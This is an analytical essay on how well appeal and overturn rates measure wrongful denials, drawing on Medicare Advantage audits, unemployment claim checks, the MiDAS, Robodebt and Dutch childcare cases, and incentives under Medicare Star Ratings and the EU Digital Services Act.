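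Even with a trial this large, extrapolating to all households is unreliable, because the small gap between the two success rates, 78% and 75%, determines the slope of a straight line that has to extend from a protest rate of 12% to 100%. That line implies that a little over half of all households would win if they protested. If the true rate for the added protests were 70% instead of 75%, a difference that sampling error could plausibly produce, the estimate would drop to about a quarter.

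The letter may also have changed the chance of winning, since it gave households an argument as well as encouragement. The researchers mostly chose households for which they could find a cheaper comparable sale, so these households may have had better cases than their neighbours. A successful protest also doesn't establish that the county made a mistake. House values are uncertain, officials settle many protests informally, and some owners protest even when the county's figure is below an independent estimate from the property website Redfin. A similar trial with health insurance denials would have a clearer, though still imperfect, standard for identifying mistakes.

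Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, tested a different kind of help in the same county. They gave 645 households a website with filing instructions and evidence for an appeal, and a random half also got an AI chatbot. The chatbot raised the share who filed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. A trial in which half of the participants appeal requires much less extrapolation than one in which 12% do. But the researchers had recruited these households, and people who agree to take part are probably more willing to appeal than most.

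Encouragement to appeal also affects some people more than others, and the chatbot had a smaller effect among less advantaged households. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) found in a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners that a lack of information and perceived discrimination contribute to the racial gap in appeals. A letter with instructions may help with the lack of information, but people who expect unfair treatment may still not appeal. If they are wrongly denied more often than others, estimates based on the added appeals will understate the error rate among the remaining denials.

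### The rise in Medicare Advantage appeals

The Medicare Advantage records look a little like an encouragement trial. According to the KFF figures, the appeal rate for prior authorization denials rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. Appeals per 1,000 denials therefore rose from 75 to 115. If the overturn rate in 2019 was between 80% and 83%, plans reversed 60 to 62 of every 1,000 denials that year and 93 in 2024. The 40 added appeals would then have succeeded about 76% to 82% of the time.

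In a real trial, that would be strong evidence that patients with good cases had not been appealing, and that many of those who still hadn't appealed had good cases too. It would also count against the idea that patients appeal nearly all the serious mistakes and don't appeal the sound denials.

But denials were not randomly assigned to 2019 or 2024, and the kinds of denials may have changed between those years. The invented figures below match both years' records, even though they assume wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal in 2024 than in 2019.

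| Per 1,000 denials | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 123 | 186 |
| Appeal rate, wrongly denied | 50% | 50% |
| Appeal rate, rightly denied | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Overall appeal rate | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Overturn rate | 82% | 81% |

In this version, plans made about 50% more errors, which led to the additional reversals. Plans may instead have become more willing to concede appeals, or started denying more of the services for which doctors routinely appeal. The pandemic and the arrival of AI-written appeals also occurred during these years. Any of these could have kept the overturn rate high while appeals increased.

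If the denials had stayed the same and people with the strongest cases had appealed first, followed by those with weaker ones, the overturn rate would have fallen as more people appealed. The records show no such fall, so either many strong cases had still not been appealed in 2019, or something besides willingness to appeal changed.

A more persuasive comparison would use a narrower change with a known date. If one hospital hired staff in July to file appeals, an analyst could compare its denials before and after July with those of similar hospitals that hired nobody, for the same plan and services. The hiring still wouldn't be random, because the hospital may have hired staff in response to a run of bad denials.

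### Capture–recapture

Biologists use capture–recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. If they tag 100 fish in a lake, later catch 50, and find tags on 10 of those, they estimate that the lake holds 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 fish. For wrongful denials, appeals could serve as one catch and an expert audit as the other:

Estimated wrongful denials = (errors found by appeals × errors found by the audit) / errors found by both

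This requires auditors to be equally likely to find an error whether or not an appeal also found it. Obvious errors break that condition, because patients are more likely to appeal them and auditors are more likely to recognise them.

Suppose an insurer has issued 1,000 wrongful denials, 400 obvious and 600 subtle. Auditors review a random quarter of all its denials and recognise every obvious error they see but only 40% of the subtle ones.

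| Type of error | Total | Found by appeals | Found by the audit | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Subtle | 600 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 160 | 56 |

The formula gives 260 × 160 / 56, or about 743 wrongful denials, which is a quarter too low. Scaling up the audit alone gives a worse estimate, 640, because the auditors overlooked many subtle errors. If they had recognised every error in their sample, capture–recapture would have given the right answer, but so would scaling up the audit alone.

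If the insurer applied the formula separately to obvious and subtle errors, it would recover the correct totals of 400 and 600 in this example. In practice, nobody has a reliable label for how obvious an error is. Separating denials by service would help only to the extent that errors within each service are about equally easy to spot.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens if an insurer's auditors concentrate on denials that patients rarely appeal, because few errors will then turn up in both records. A small overlap also makes the estimate less certain. If the two methods have only six errors in common, one more shared error would lower the estimate by about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues considered this method for online platforms and rejected it as "unstable to the point of uselessness", because the chance of finding an error varies so much from one post to the next.

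### Measuring the difference between two systems

A regulator may care more about whether new software increases wrongful denials than about their total number. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published a method for answering such questions under selective labels. D'Amour explains that a randomized trial can measure the difference in errors between two systems even if nobody can count all the errors either system makes.

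In the invented trial described earlier, reviewers denied 140 of 1,000 requests when they saw the software's output and 110 of 1,000 when they didn't. To illustrate the method, suppose experts then checked only the approved requests.

| Software's output | Approved | Approved and met the rules | Approved and broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 860 | 830 | 30 |
| Hidden | 890 | 850 | 40 |

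Because the requests were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number that met the rules. If reviewers approved 20 fewer of these when they saw the software's output, they must have wrongly denied 20 more. The other 10 extra denials were correct. The experts could work this out without examining any denied requests, though they wouldn't know whether the two groups had 20 and 40 wrongful denials or 80 and 100.

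The calculation doesn't use appeals, so it doesn't matter who files them. It does assume that the two groups' requests don't affect each other, and that whether a request meets the rules doesn't depend on how the reviewer reached a decision. A difference of 20 between two groups of 1,000 could easily arise by chance, so a real trial would need many more requests.

The method gives only a range for software that nobody has put into use. Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would have approved 120 of those 300. Nobody knows how many of the 120 would have repaid, so the difference in average error cost between the model and the officers can't be calculated exactly. If refusing a good borrower costs ℓ times as much as approving a bad one, the range for that difference is (1 + ℓ) × 12% of the cost of one bad loan. When the two mistakes cost the same, the range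 is 24% of that cost per applicant. Data from a randomized trial of two groups of loan officers who follow different rules can narrow the range, because each group approves some applicants whom the other would refuse.

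## How do appeal records compare with independent checks of the same decisions?

Experts can measure the wrongful denial rate directly by re-reviewing a random sample of denials, because the sample includes denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG did this in Medicare Advantage for its 2022 report, and its reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Around that time, plans were reversing at least three-quarters of the denials that people appealed.

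### The 2022 audit

HHS OIG asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of members, for a list of every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. The lists contained about 283,000 denials, and all but 12,452 were refusals to pay for care already given. The auditors randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. They sampled a smaller fraction of the denials from insurers that had the most, so that no company had to hand over an unreasonable number of files. They then weighted the results to correct for this.

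Seventy of the 500 cases did not belong in the study, and 67 of those were payment denials. Some were duplicate bills, and others were for services that a plan already covered through a fixed fee, so the provider expected no further payment. By the auditors' figures, such cases made up about 41% of the payment denials on the lists. If insurers' published counts include them, D is much larger than the number of real refusals to pay.

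Specialists in medical billing and Medicare's rules checked the remaining 430 files, and doctors also read 162 of them. If one doctor decided that a service was unnecessary, the auditors accepted the denial, but three doctors had to agree that a service was necessary. This probably makes the estimates a little low, since two colleagues could catch a doctor's mistake in the patient's favour, but a mistake in the plan's favour could go unnoticed.

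| Share of denials | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization: met Medicare's rules | 13.3% | 8.9–19.3% |
| Prior authorization: met the rules, and the plan reversed within three months | 2.8% | 1.4–5.7% |
| Payment: met Medicare's rules and the plan's billing rules | 18.1% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Payment: met the rules, and the plan reversed within three months | 6.3% | 3.0–12.9% |

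Within three months, plans had corrected about 21% of the wrongful prior authorization denials and 35% of the wrongful payment denials. Of the 30 wrongful prior authorization denials in the sample, plans had reversed seven on appeal and two after the provider contacted the plan in some other way. The other 21 still stood.

One of the 21 was a hospital bed for a 93-year-old with epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. The plan had refused it on the mistaken ground that the patient's only recorded diagnosis was high blood pressure. Another was a stay in a rehabilitation hospital for a stroke patient who had trouble swallowing. On appeal, plans had reversed three of the seven wrongful denials of post-hospital care, but none of the four for equipment such as beds and walkers. People may have been less willing to appeal denials of cheaper items, although 11 cases are too few to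 be sure.

### The audit against the appeal record

According to HHS OIG, Medicare Advantage plans denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials, or 5.7%, on appeal. If every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, at least 5.7% of denials were wrongful. The audit estimated 13.3%, with a lower confidence bound of 8.9%. Using the 75% overturn rate as the error rate would give a figure five to six times the audit's estimate and nearly four times the top of its confidence interval. Using the share of all denials that were reversed would give less than half the estimate.

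KFF's figures cover every plan for a whole year, while the audit covers 15 insurers for one week. The difference probably matters little, because the reversed share in KFF's figures was a little over 6% in 2019, the year of the audit.

The standard used to judge denials matters more. HHS OIG counted a denial as wrongful if the request met Medicare's coverage rules, but it could not always tell whether CMS would have let the plan add its own clinical criteria. Such criteria contributed to 17 of the 30 wrongful denials and were the only recorded cause of 11. If CMS would have accepted the plan's criteria in all 11, the wrongful denial rate would fall to roughly 8%, ignoring the sample weights, which is still slightly above 5.7%.

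After the auditors asked for the files, insurers reversed only one of the 21 prior authorization denials that still stood, but 12 of the 15 wrongful payment denials they had not already corrected. Payment errors were mostly matters of fact, such as an authorization that a clerk or a computer had missed, and insurers could hardly dispute them. Many of the prior authorization denials came from disagreements about the rules.

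### What the audit implies about reversals and selection

The audit also gives a rough estimate of ε, the false-reversal share. Plans reversed 5.7% of prior authorization denials on appeal in 2018, but in the audit only 2.8% of denials were both wrongful and reversed. If both figures describe the same population, about half of all reversals concerned denials that the auditors would have accepted. Given the confidence interval for the 2.8%, that share could be anywhere from almost none to three-quarters. The auditors stopped counting reversals after three months, so one-half is more likely too high than too low.

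We can use this estimate to separate the effect of selection from the effect of false reversals. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials. If wrongful denials made up 2.8 of those 7.5 percentage points, about 21% of wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with about 5.4% of rightly denied ones. That makes k, the ratio of the two appeal rates, about 4.

Reviewers who applied the auditors' standard would then have overturned about 37% of appeals (2.8 out of 7.5). So selection accounts for the rise from 13% of all denials to 37% of appealed ones. The further rise to an overturn rate above 80% comes from plans reversing denials that the auditors would have upheld. If every reversed denial had been wrong by the auditors' standard, wrong denials would have had to be about 26 or more times as likely to be appealed as correct ones (k ≥ 26) to fit the same records.

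These numbers rest on nine reversed cases, and a few more or fewer would change them considerably. But they suggest that the odds formula can be far off in Medicare Advantage even with a good value of k. With a k of 4 and an overturn rate of 81%, the formula would imply that 52% of denials were wrongful, four times the share the auditors found.

Applying the 13% to current denials would be a mistake. Plans issued 4.1 million prior authorization denials in 2024, up from 1.5 million in 2018, and reversed 9.3% of the 2024 denials. If the wrongful denial rate were still 13.3% and every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, plans would be correcting 70% of their wrongful denials on appeal, compared with 21% in the audit. Either the wrongful denial rate has risen or a fair number of the reversals overturned correct denials. The rules have also changed. HHS OIG lists its three recommendations from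 the audit, including new CMS guidance on plans' own clinical criteria, as implemented between September 2023 and July 2025.

### Payment denials

For payments, the appeal record is an even poorer guide. Plans refused 56.2 million payment requests in 2018 and reversed 258,524 of those denials on appeal, or 0.46%. To make the audit's results comparable with that rate, we can express them as a share of every payment denial on the insurers' lists, including the duplicates and other cases that the auditors set aside. On that basis, 10.7% of payment denials were wrongful, and plans reversed about 3.8% of all payment denials within three months because the denials were wrong.

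Plans corrected about eight times as many payment errors as the appeal count indicates. The main reason for the difference is that providers with contracts file a "dispute" under the plan's own procedure instead of an appeal. The figure of 0.46% is a valid lower limit, but the true rate was more than 20 times as high.

Even repeated disputes did not always correct a wrong denial. One insurer had authorized surgery to replace an 80-year-old's defibrillator, then denied the provider's $401 claim six times, saying it had no authorization on file. It reversed the denial only after the auditors asked for the case.

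### Refused unemployment claims

Unemployment insurance in the United States, which state agencies run under federal oversight, has a permanent audit of this kind. Each agency draws random samples of refused claims every week for a program called Denied Claims Accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Federal regulations require the agency to investigate the sampled claims itself (U.S. Department of Labor, *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*). *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that investigators in every state check at least 150 refusals a year of each of three types.

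A "monetary" denial means that the worker had earned too little or worked too few hours to qualify. A "separation" denial is based on how the job ended, such as when the worker quit without good cause. A "nonseparation" denial is for any other reason, such as failing to look for work or to file a required report. The table below gives O'Rourke's national results for 2023. Its fourth column excludes errors that the agency could not have detected even if it had followed its procedures correctly.

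| Type of denial | Improper | Of these, undetectable by normal procedure | Improper and detectable | Improper denials already corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 11.3% | 45% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Separation | 11.1% | 21% | 8.8% | 2% |
| Nonseparation | 12.9% | 38% | 8.1% | 10% |

The investigators interview people and collect new facts, whereas HHS OIG's reviewers relied on the insurers' files. The investigators count a denial as improper if the worker was entitled to benefits, even if the agency had no way to know, for example because an employer underreported wages. Counting only denials that were wrong given the information the agency could have obtained lowers the error rates to between 6% and 9%.

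Agencies had corrected few of the improper denials, either through appeals or on their own initiative, by the time the investigators finished. The last column leaves out any appeals the remaining workers won later, so it may understate how many errors agencies eventually corrected.

The agencies look much worse in appeal records. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all cases in the year to September 2016, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That is more than three times any of the national error rates for 2023. The comparison is loose because it uses one state's figure from seven years before the national ones, and because employers can also appeal when an agency grants benefits.

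The sampling program also shows selection directly, though through recalculations rather than appeals. In some monetary cases, the agency had recalculated the worker's eligibility before its investigators checked the denial, perhaps because the worker had spotted a mistake in the wage record. O'Rourke's figures imply that 22% of these denials were improper, compared with 6% of those the agency had not recalculated. Improperly denied workers were about 2.2 times as likely as properly denied ones to have had a recalculation. A regulator who looked only at the recalculated cases would have estimated the error rate at about twice its true level.

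California's error rate depends on what counts as an error, just as the rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals depended on whether a badly explained decision counted as wrong. Investigators found some error in 97% of California's monetary denials in 2023, but only 26% of the denials were improper. In most of the others, the agency had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent earnings, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. State figures like these come from small samples. California's had 134 monetary denials, so the 26% could easily be off by seven points in either direction.

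### Mistakes that few people appealed

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system that, among other tasks, decided whether benefit recipients had committed fraud. A finding of fraud could carry a penalty of four times the benefits. One woman in Kalamazoo had collected $6,800, and the agency demanded about $27,000 from her without a hearing.

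Appeals revealed the problem fairly early. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, and that August the agency took back 8,500 cases to review. Its staff confirmed fraud in 582 of the first 7,328, or 8% (FOX 17, *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud*, 2015). The state's auditor general found that fraud was confirmed in the same share of cases that judges had decided (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The other 92% of those included cases that judges dismissed or sent back to the agency, so not all of them were rulings that the person was innocent. However, the agency's staff had no such procedural reasons to clear people, and they cleared the same share.

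The agency later reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Such evidence is unusual because it requires no extrapolation from a sample.

| Unappealed fraud findings | Number | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total of 43,928 reversals. Investigators seem to have prevented many errors, although the system may also have sent them different kinds of cases.

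Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period had ended in appeals. The appeal rate was therefore about 7%, or up to 18% if the agency separately counted the 8,500 cases it took back. At either rate, wrongly accused people were between four and five times as likely to appeal as rightly accused ones. This ratio is close to the value of k that the 2022 audit implies for Medicare Advantage. The two systems' appeal records also look similar, but their error rates differ.

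| Decisions | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Wrongful share in the later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, 2019 | 7.5% | above 80% | 13% |
| MiDAS fraud findings, 2013–15 | 7–18% | about 92% | 70% |

For MiDAS, the overturn rate was a much better guide to the true error rate than the lower limit, which would have been between 7% and 16%. But for Medicare Advantage, the lower limit was closer. Nobody could have known from the appeal figures alone which measure was closer in either case.

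Michigan's review was less independent than HHS OIG's. New managers at the agency, under pressure from lawmakers, were re-examining their predecessors' work, which may have made them quicker to clear people. The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. At an earlier stage of the review, only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The woman in Kalamazoo no longer faced the penalty, but the agency still wanted the original $6,800 back. The 70% figure is therefore a fair measure of false fraud accusations, but it would be far too high as a measure of debts that people did not owe.

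The agency was slower to help people who had not appealed. In the fall of 2015 it said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It finished reviewing the unappealed cases in August 2017, almost two years after its staff had rejected 92% of the appealed ones. It had refunded about $722,000 by May 2017 and was still refunding more than $20.8 million that August.

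### Reversals that changed nothing

In Australia, people deciding appeals identified the exact legal fault in an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, almost three years before the government abandoned it. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. If someone could not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the annual income evenly over the recorded periods of employment and calculated a debt from the average.

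Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If her employer's record wrongly covered the whole year, the software would average her pay to A$500 a fortnight. It would then record undeclared income for the months she was out of work, although she had truthfully reported none. To clear herself, she might need payslips from several years before.

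In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions in welfare cases, and the government did not challenge these rulings at the higher level, where decisions are public, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them. The agency changed the outcome for each person who had appealed but kept using averages for everyone else. In November 2019, facing a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund about A$720 million.

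A ruling that one person's payslips had been misread and a ruling that the whole method was unlawful each add one to R, so an overturn rate would have hidden the most important difference between these appeals. The second ruling would have justified reviewing every debt the agency had calculated from averages, even if it had been the year's only successful appeal. Many other people won reductions by producing old payslips. Those cases would have looked like missing paperwork, although the agency had no sound basis for demanding the money.

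### A court that shared the error

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is the most serious problem for using appeals to judge decisions, because for years the highest court that heard the appeals agreed with the tax authority. The authority paid parents a benefit in advance to cover most of their childcare costs, and parents paid the rest. A risk-scoring model helped staff choose which claims to examine. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

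For example, a family with €10,000 in childcare costs might receive €8,000 in benefits and owe the remaining €2,000 itself. If the parents could document only €9,500 of the costs, a proportionate recovery would be €400, or 80% of the undocumented €500. Under the strict reading, they had to repay the full €8,000.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these disputes, held for years that the law required this. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could take individual circumstances into account. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice and criticised the courts along with the government and parliament. The cabinet resigned the following month.

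Until the court changed its mind, a low overturn rate would have made the recoveries look sound. Calculating limits would have added to the error, because each parent who appealed and lost would have lowered the upper limit on W. More appeals would not have helped as long as the judges accepted the strict reading, and neither would a random audit whose reviewers followed the court.

In August 2017, more than two years before the court changed its position, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. He can assess whether the government has treated people properly as well as whether it has followed the law.

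## What happens when the overturn rate is published or rewarded?

An insurer that gains or loses money based on its appeal results has a reason to manage those results as well as the decisions behind them. Medicare creates this incentive through its Star Ratings, the yearly scores from one to five that it publishes for Medicare Advantage contracts. The ratings determine insurers' bonus payments and affect their rebates, according to CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026). Healthcare Dive reports that insurers particularly want to reach four stars because that brings higher bonuses.

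### The Star Ratings measures

Two of the measures use cases that plans forward to the independent review entity, and CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) define both. "Reviewing Appeals Decisions" is the share of reviewed cases in which the entity sided with the plan:

Score = upheld / (upheld + partly overturned + overturned)

One of CMS's two appeals measures is 100% minus the second-level overturn rate. CMS presents it to the public as the "fairness" of a plan's appeal decisions. The other, "Plan Makes Timely Decisions about Appeals", is the share of cases that the plan handled on time, based on when the second-level reviewer received the file.

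For the 2026 ratings, CMS used cases the entity received during 2024. It ignored later rulings by administrative law judges and gave no score to contracts with ten or fewer reviewed cases. The table shows the CMS thresholds for the fairness score and what they mean for a contract with 50 reviewed cases.

| Stars | Share upheld | Cases the plan can lose out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 98% to under 100% | 1 |
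| 3 | 96% to under 98% | 2 |
| 2 | 83% to under 96% | 3 to 8 |
| 1 | Under 83% | 9 or more |

A contract with only 11 reviewed cases drops from five stars to two if one decision is overturned. The star thresholds can also change from year to year. About half of the draft thresholds for the 2027 ratings, across all measures, were harder to meet than before, according to Healthcare Dive.

Neither measure has much effect on its own. In CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights*, each has a weight of 2 out of a total of 57 for all health plan measures. Falling from five stars to two on one of them would lower a contract's weighted average by about a tenth of a star (3 × 2/57). HHS OIG thought that even the maximum deduction on an earlier measure of similar weight, about 3% of the rating, was unlikely to change a contract's stars. Most contracts therefore have little at stake in a single appeal,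 but one just above the four-star cutoff could lose its higher bonus over a few cases.

Both measures remain in force for now, but in April 2026 CMS decided to drop them from the 2029 ratings, which will use results from 2027, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. Cases that reach the outside reviewer in 2026 should still count, toward the 2028 ratings, but cases that arrive from January 2027 will not. CMS will keep publishing the results on a separate display page, according to a summary of the rule by PQA (2026), which develops measures of how well patients use medicines.

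CMS said its main reasons for removing measures like these were that most plans score so high that the results no longer help people choose between them, and that some measures rest on so few cases that a small change can move a plan's stars. Average performance on the two appeal measures had reached 95% or more, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

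A high average rate of upheld decisions does not establish that plans decide appeals well. The independent review entity upheld about 90% of the cases it reviewed in 2014–16. If it now upholds a larger share, plans may be making better decisions, or they may be sending it fewer of the cases they could lose.

### Conceding before the outside review

Suppose patients appeal 1,000 denials, and the plan's doctors sort them into 700 clear mistakes, 200 sound denials and 100 doubtful ones. The outside reviewer would overturn half of the doubtful denials and 3% of the sound ones if they reached it. The plan reverses the clear mistakes and must decide what to do with the doubtful cases.

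| Policy on the 100 doubtful cases | Plan reverses | Outside reviewer sees | Outside reviewer overturns | Plan's overturn rate | Fairness score | Patients who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the denials | 700 | 300 | 56 | 70% | 81% (1 star) | 756 |
| Concede the appeals | 800 | 200 | 6 | 80% | 97% (3 stars) | 806 |
| Refuse to process the appeals | 700 | 200 | 6 | 78% | 97% (3 stars) | 706 |

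If the plan concedes the doubtful cases, it gains two stars on this measure and its own overturn rate rises by ten points, although its first decisions are the same. A plan can also concede a case after forwarding it. CMS then excludes the case from the fairness score but still counts it in the timeliness score.

KFF describes this incentive in its analysis of post-hospital care and notes that conceding is more attractive to an insurer that expects few appeals. In June 2024, insurers reversed about 171 of every 1,000 nursing facility denials on appeal and left the other 829 in place. At traditional Medicare's average of $16,000 a stay, the 171 stays would cost about $2.7 million, and the other 829 would have cost $13.3 million. The insurer saves less than $13.3 million because it pays for other care for many of those patients, but a plan could still concede every appeal and keep most of the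 saving. KFF raises this as a possible explanation for the high overturn rate and doesn't claim that insurers plan it.

KFF reports an explanation from HHS OIG that is more favorable to the plans, which is that automatic outside review may make them check their denials more carefully. If so, the additional reversals correct real errors, and the threat of review has the effect Congress or a regulator would want.

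Plans might concede appeals to correct errors or to protect their ratings, and either would produce a high overturn rate at the plan and a high fairness score. Experts could help distinguish the two by re-reviewing the conceded cases using only the original evidence. They would mostly find wrongful denials if plans were correcting errors, and mostly sound or doubtful denials if plans were protecting their ratings. The 2022 audit's rough estimate that about half of all reversals were false is only weak evidence, since missing paperwork could account for many of them. Both explanations are probably true of some appeals.

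Automatic forwarding will continue in 2027, but losing a forwarded case will no longer hurt a plan's star rating, which will provide another test of the reward's effect. If plans start conceding a smaller share of the same kinds of appeals, the ratings were probably responsible for some of the earlier concessions. If the share stays the same, the ratings probably mattered little, although plans might also keep conceding out of habit or to avoid the cost of outside review.

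### Appeals that plans refuse to process

The last row of the table is worse for patients, yet it produces the same fairness score as conceding. It has a real counterpart. In 2024, some plans protected their scores by properly overturning denials, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *Comment on CMS 4212-P* (2025). More commonly, the letter argues, plans wrongly told patients that they could not appeal certain refusals of inpatient hospital care, and then declined to process the appeals. (The letter's date of January 2025 must be a slip for 2026, since it responds to a proposal from November 2025.)

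The letter gives no figures, and physician advisors usually work for hospitals, which earn more when an insurer pays for an inpatient stay. But CMS had already confirmed part of the complaint. The letter quotes the agency as saying that many insurers had been "misapplying the regulation and improperly denying enrollees appeal access", and CMS reworded the regulation to remove any doubt. Many patients had received no notice when a plan downgraded their stay from inpatient to outpatient. CMS's statement does not establish that plans did this to protect their ratings, since they could have misread the rule or wanted to avoid paying for the stay.

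Whatever the motive, the overturn rate leaves these cases out. A patient who gets no notice is unlikely to appeal, and the outside reviewer can't overturn a denial it never receives.

### Lowering the overturn rate without better decisions

The Star Ratings reward plans for losing few cases at the second level, which can raise the plan's own overturn rate. Public criticism may lower it, because a plan that reverses 80% of its appealed denials looks careless. An operator can lower its rate without improving its first decisions.

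In the invented example below, an operator starts with 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrongful. People appeal 100 of the wrongful denials and 40 of the rightful ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Each later row makes one change to that starting point.

| Change | Denials | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrongful denials left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 140 | 100 | 71% | 100 |
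| Reviewers reject 30 appeals that should succeed | 1,000 | 140 | 70 | 50% | 130 |
| Vague letters deter 60 people with strong cases | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 160 |
| Staff fix 60 wrongful denials by phone before a formal appeal | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 100 |
| Staff approve 100 clear cases at the start, 60 of which would have led to appeals | 900 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 60 |

The overturn rate falls from 71% to 50% in every case. Rejecting sound appeals and deterring people from appealing both leave more patients without care they are entitled to. Fixing denials by phone doesn't change the number of uncorrected errors, though those 60 patients may get their care sooner. Only the last change improves the first decisions, which also helps people who would never have appealed.

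A regulator who rewarded the drop to 50% would therefore reward all four changes equally. Agarwal and colleagues likewise warn platforms that granting fewer appeals reduces the number of reversals without correcting any wrongful removals. They conclude that a fall in reversals always needs an explanation before anyone calls it an improvement. They also want someone outside the company to set the rules for the count in advance, including which decisions to include and how strict the appeal reviewers must be.

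Good changes can also raise the overturn rate. Suppose the operator in the example writes clearer letters explaining why a rule excludes a service, and appeals from rightly denied people drop from 40 to 10. The overturn rate rises to 91% (100 of 110). The operator looks worse, even though nobody is worse off and 30 people avoid a hopeless appeal.

### Denial letters and the 2015 audits

When CMS audited 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in 2015, it cited 63 of their 140 contracts (45%) for sending denial letters that lacked important required information, according to HHS OIG. Some letters didn't clearly explain the denial, some contained mistakes, and some were too hard for patients to understand. CMS chose the insurers partly based on risk, so 45% is not an estimate for the whole program.

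HHS OIG suggested that confusing denial letters might be one reason so few people appealed, but it did not measure their effect. If a confusing letter discouraged everyone equally, the overturn rate would barely change. The rate would fall if the letter mainly stopped people with strong cases, for instance by hiding a factual mistake that the patient would have recognised. A plan could test this by randomly assigning patients to receive one of two versions of the letter and comparing the appeals that follow.

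The same audits found problems with the denials themselves. CMS cited 79 of the contracts (56%) for inappropriately denying requests, including 67 that had not made proper efforts to obtain missing information. It fined nine insurers a total of $1.9 million, in amounts from $3,300 to $1 million. It also barred two insurers, which may have been among the nine, from enrolling new members until they fixed their violations.

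These findings had almost no effect on the Star Ratings. Of the 22 contracts that CMS barred from new enrollment, six had ratings of four stars or more for the same year. From 2019, CMS also removed the measure through which audit penalties could lower a rating. Most insurers supported the removal, partly because CMS does not audit every contract each year, so the penalties fell only on the contracts it audited. That is a fair objection to comparing contracts on audit results, but appeal results have a similar weakness because they cover only the denials that somebody contested. A plan also has far more influence over which denials are contested than over which files an auditor opens.

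### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on how they use automated systems to moderate content, with indicators of the systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms must give those indicators for each official EU language. A 2024 European Commission regulation supplies the reporting template, in which platforms give the accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall of automated removals and explain how they calculated them.

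Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could report it by re-reviewing a random sample of removals, using the outcomes of users' complaints, or only describing its systems in words. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2026) check Instagram's reports against its other disclosures. They found that platforms' reporting used labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". According to Agarwal and colleagues, these are not equivalent measures. Sekwenz and colleagues treat inconsistencies between the disclosures as reasons to investigate, not as counts of wrong decisions.

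Complaint outcomes are the easiest basis for an accuracy figure, because the platform already has the records. Suppose a platform removes one million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and reverses 30,000 of the removals after complaints. If it defines accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse, it can report 97%, although only 90% of its removals were correct. If it hides the complaint form and reversals drop to 10,000, its reported accuracy rises to 99%, and with no complaints it would be 100%.

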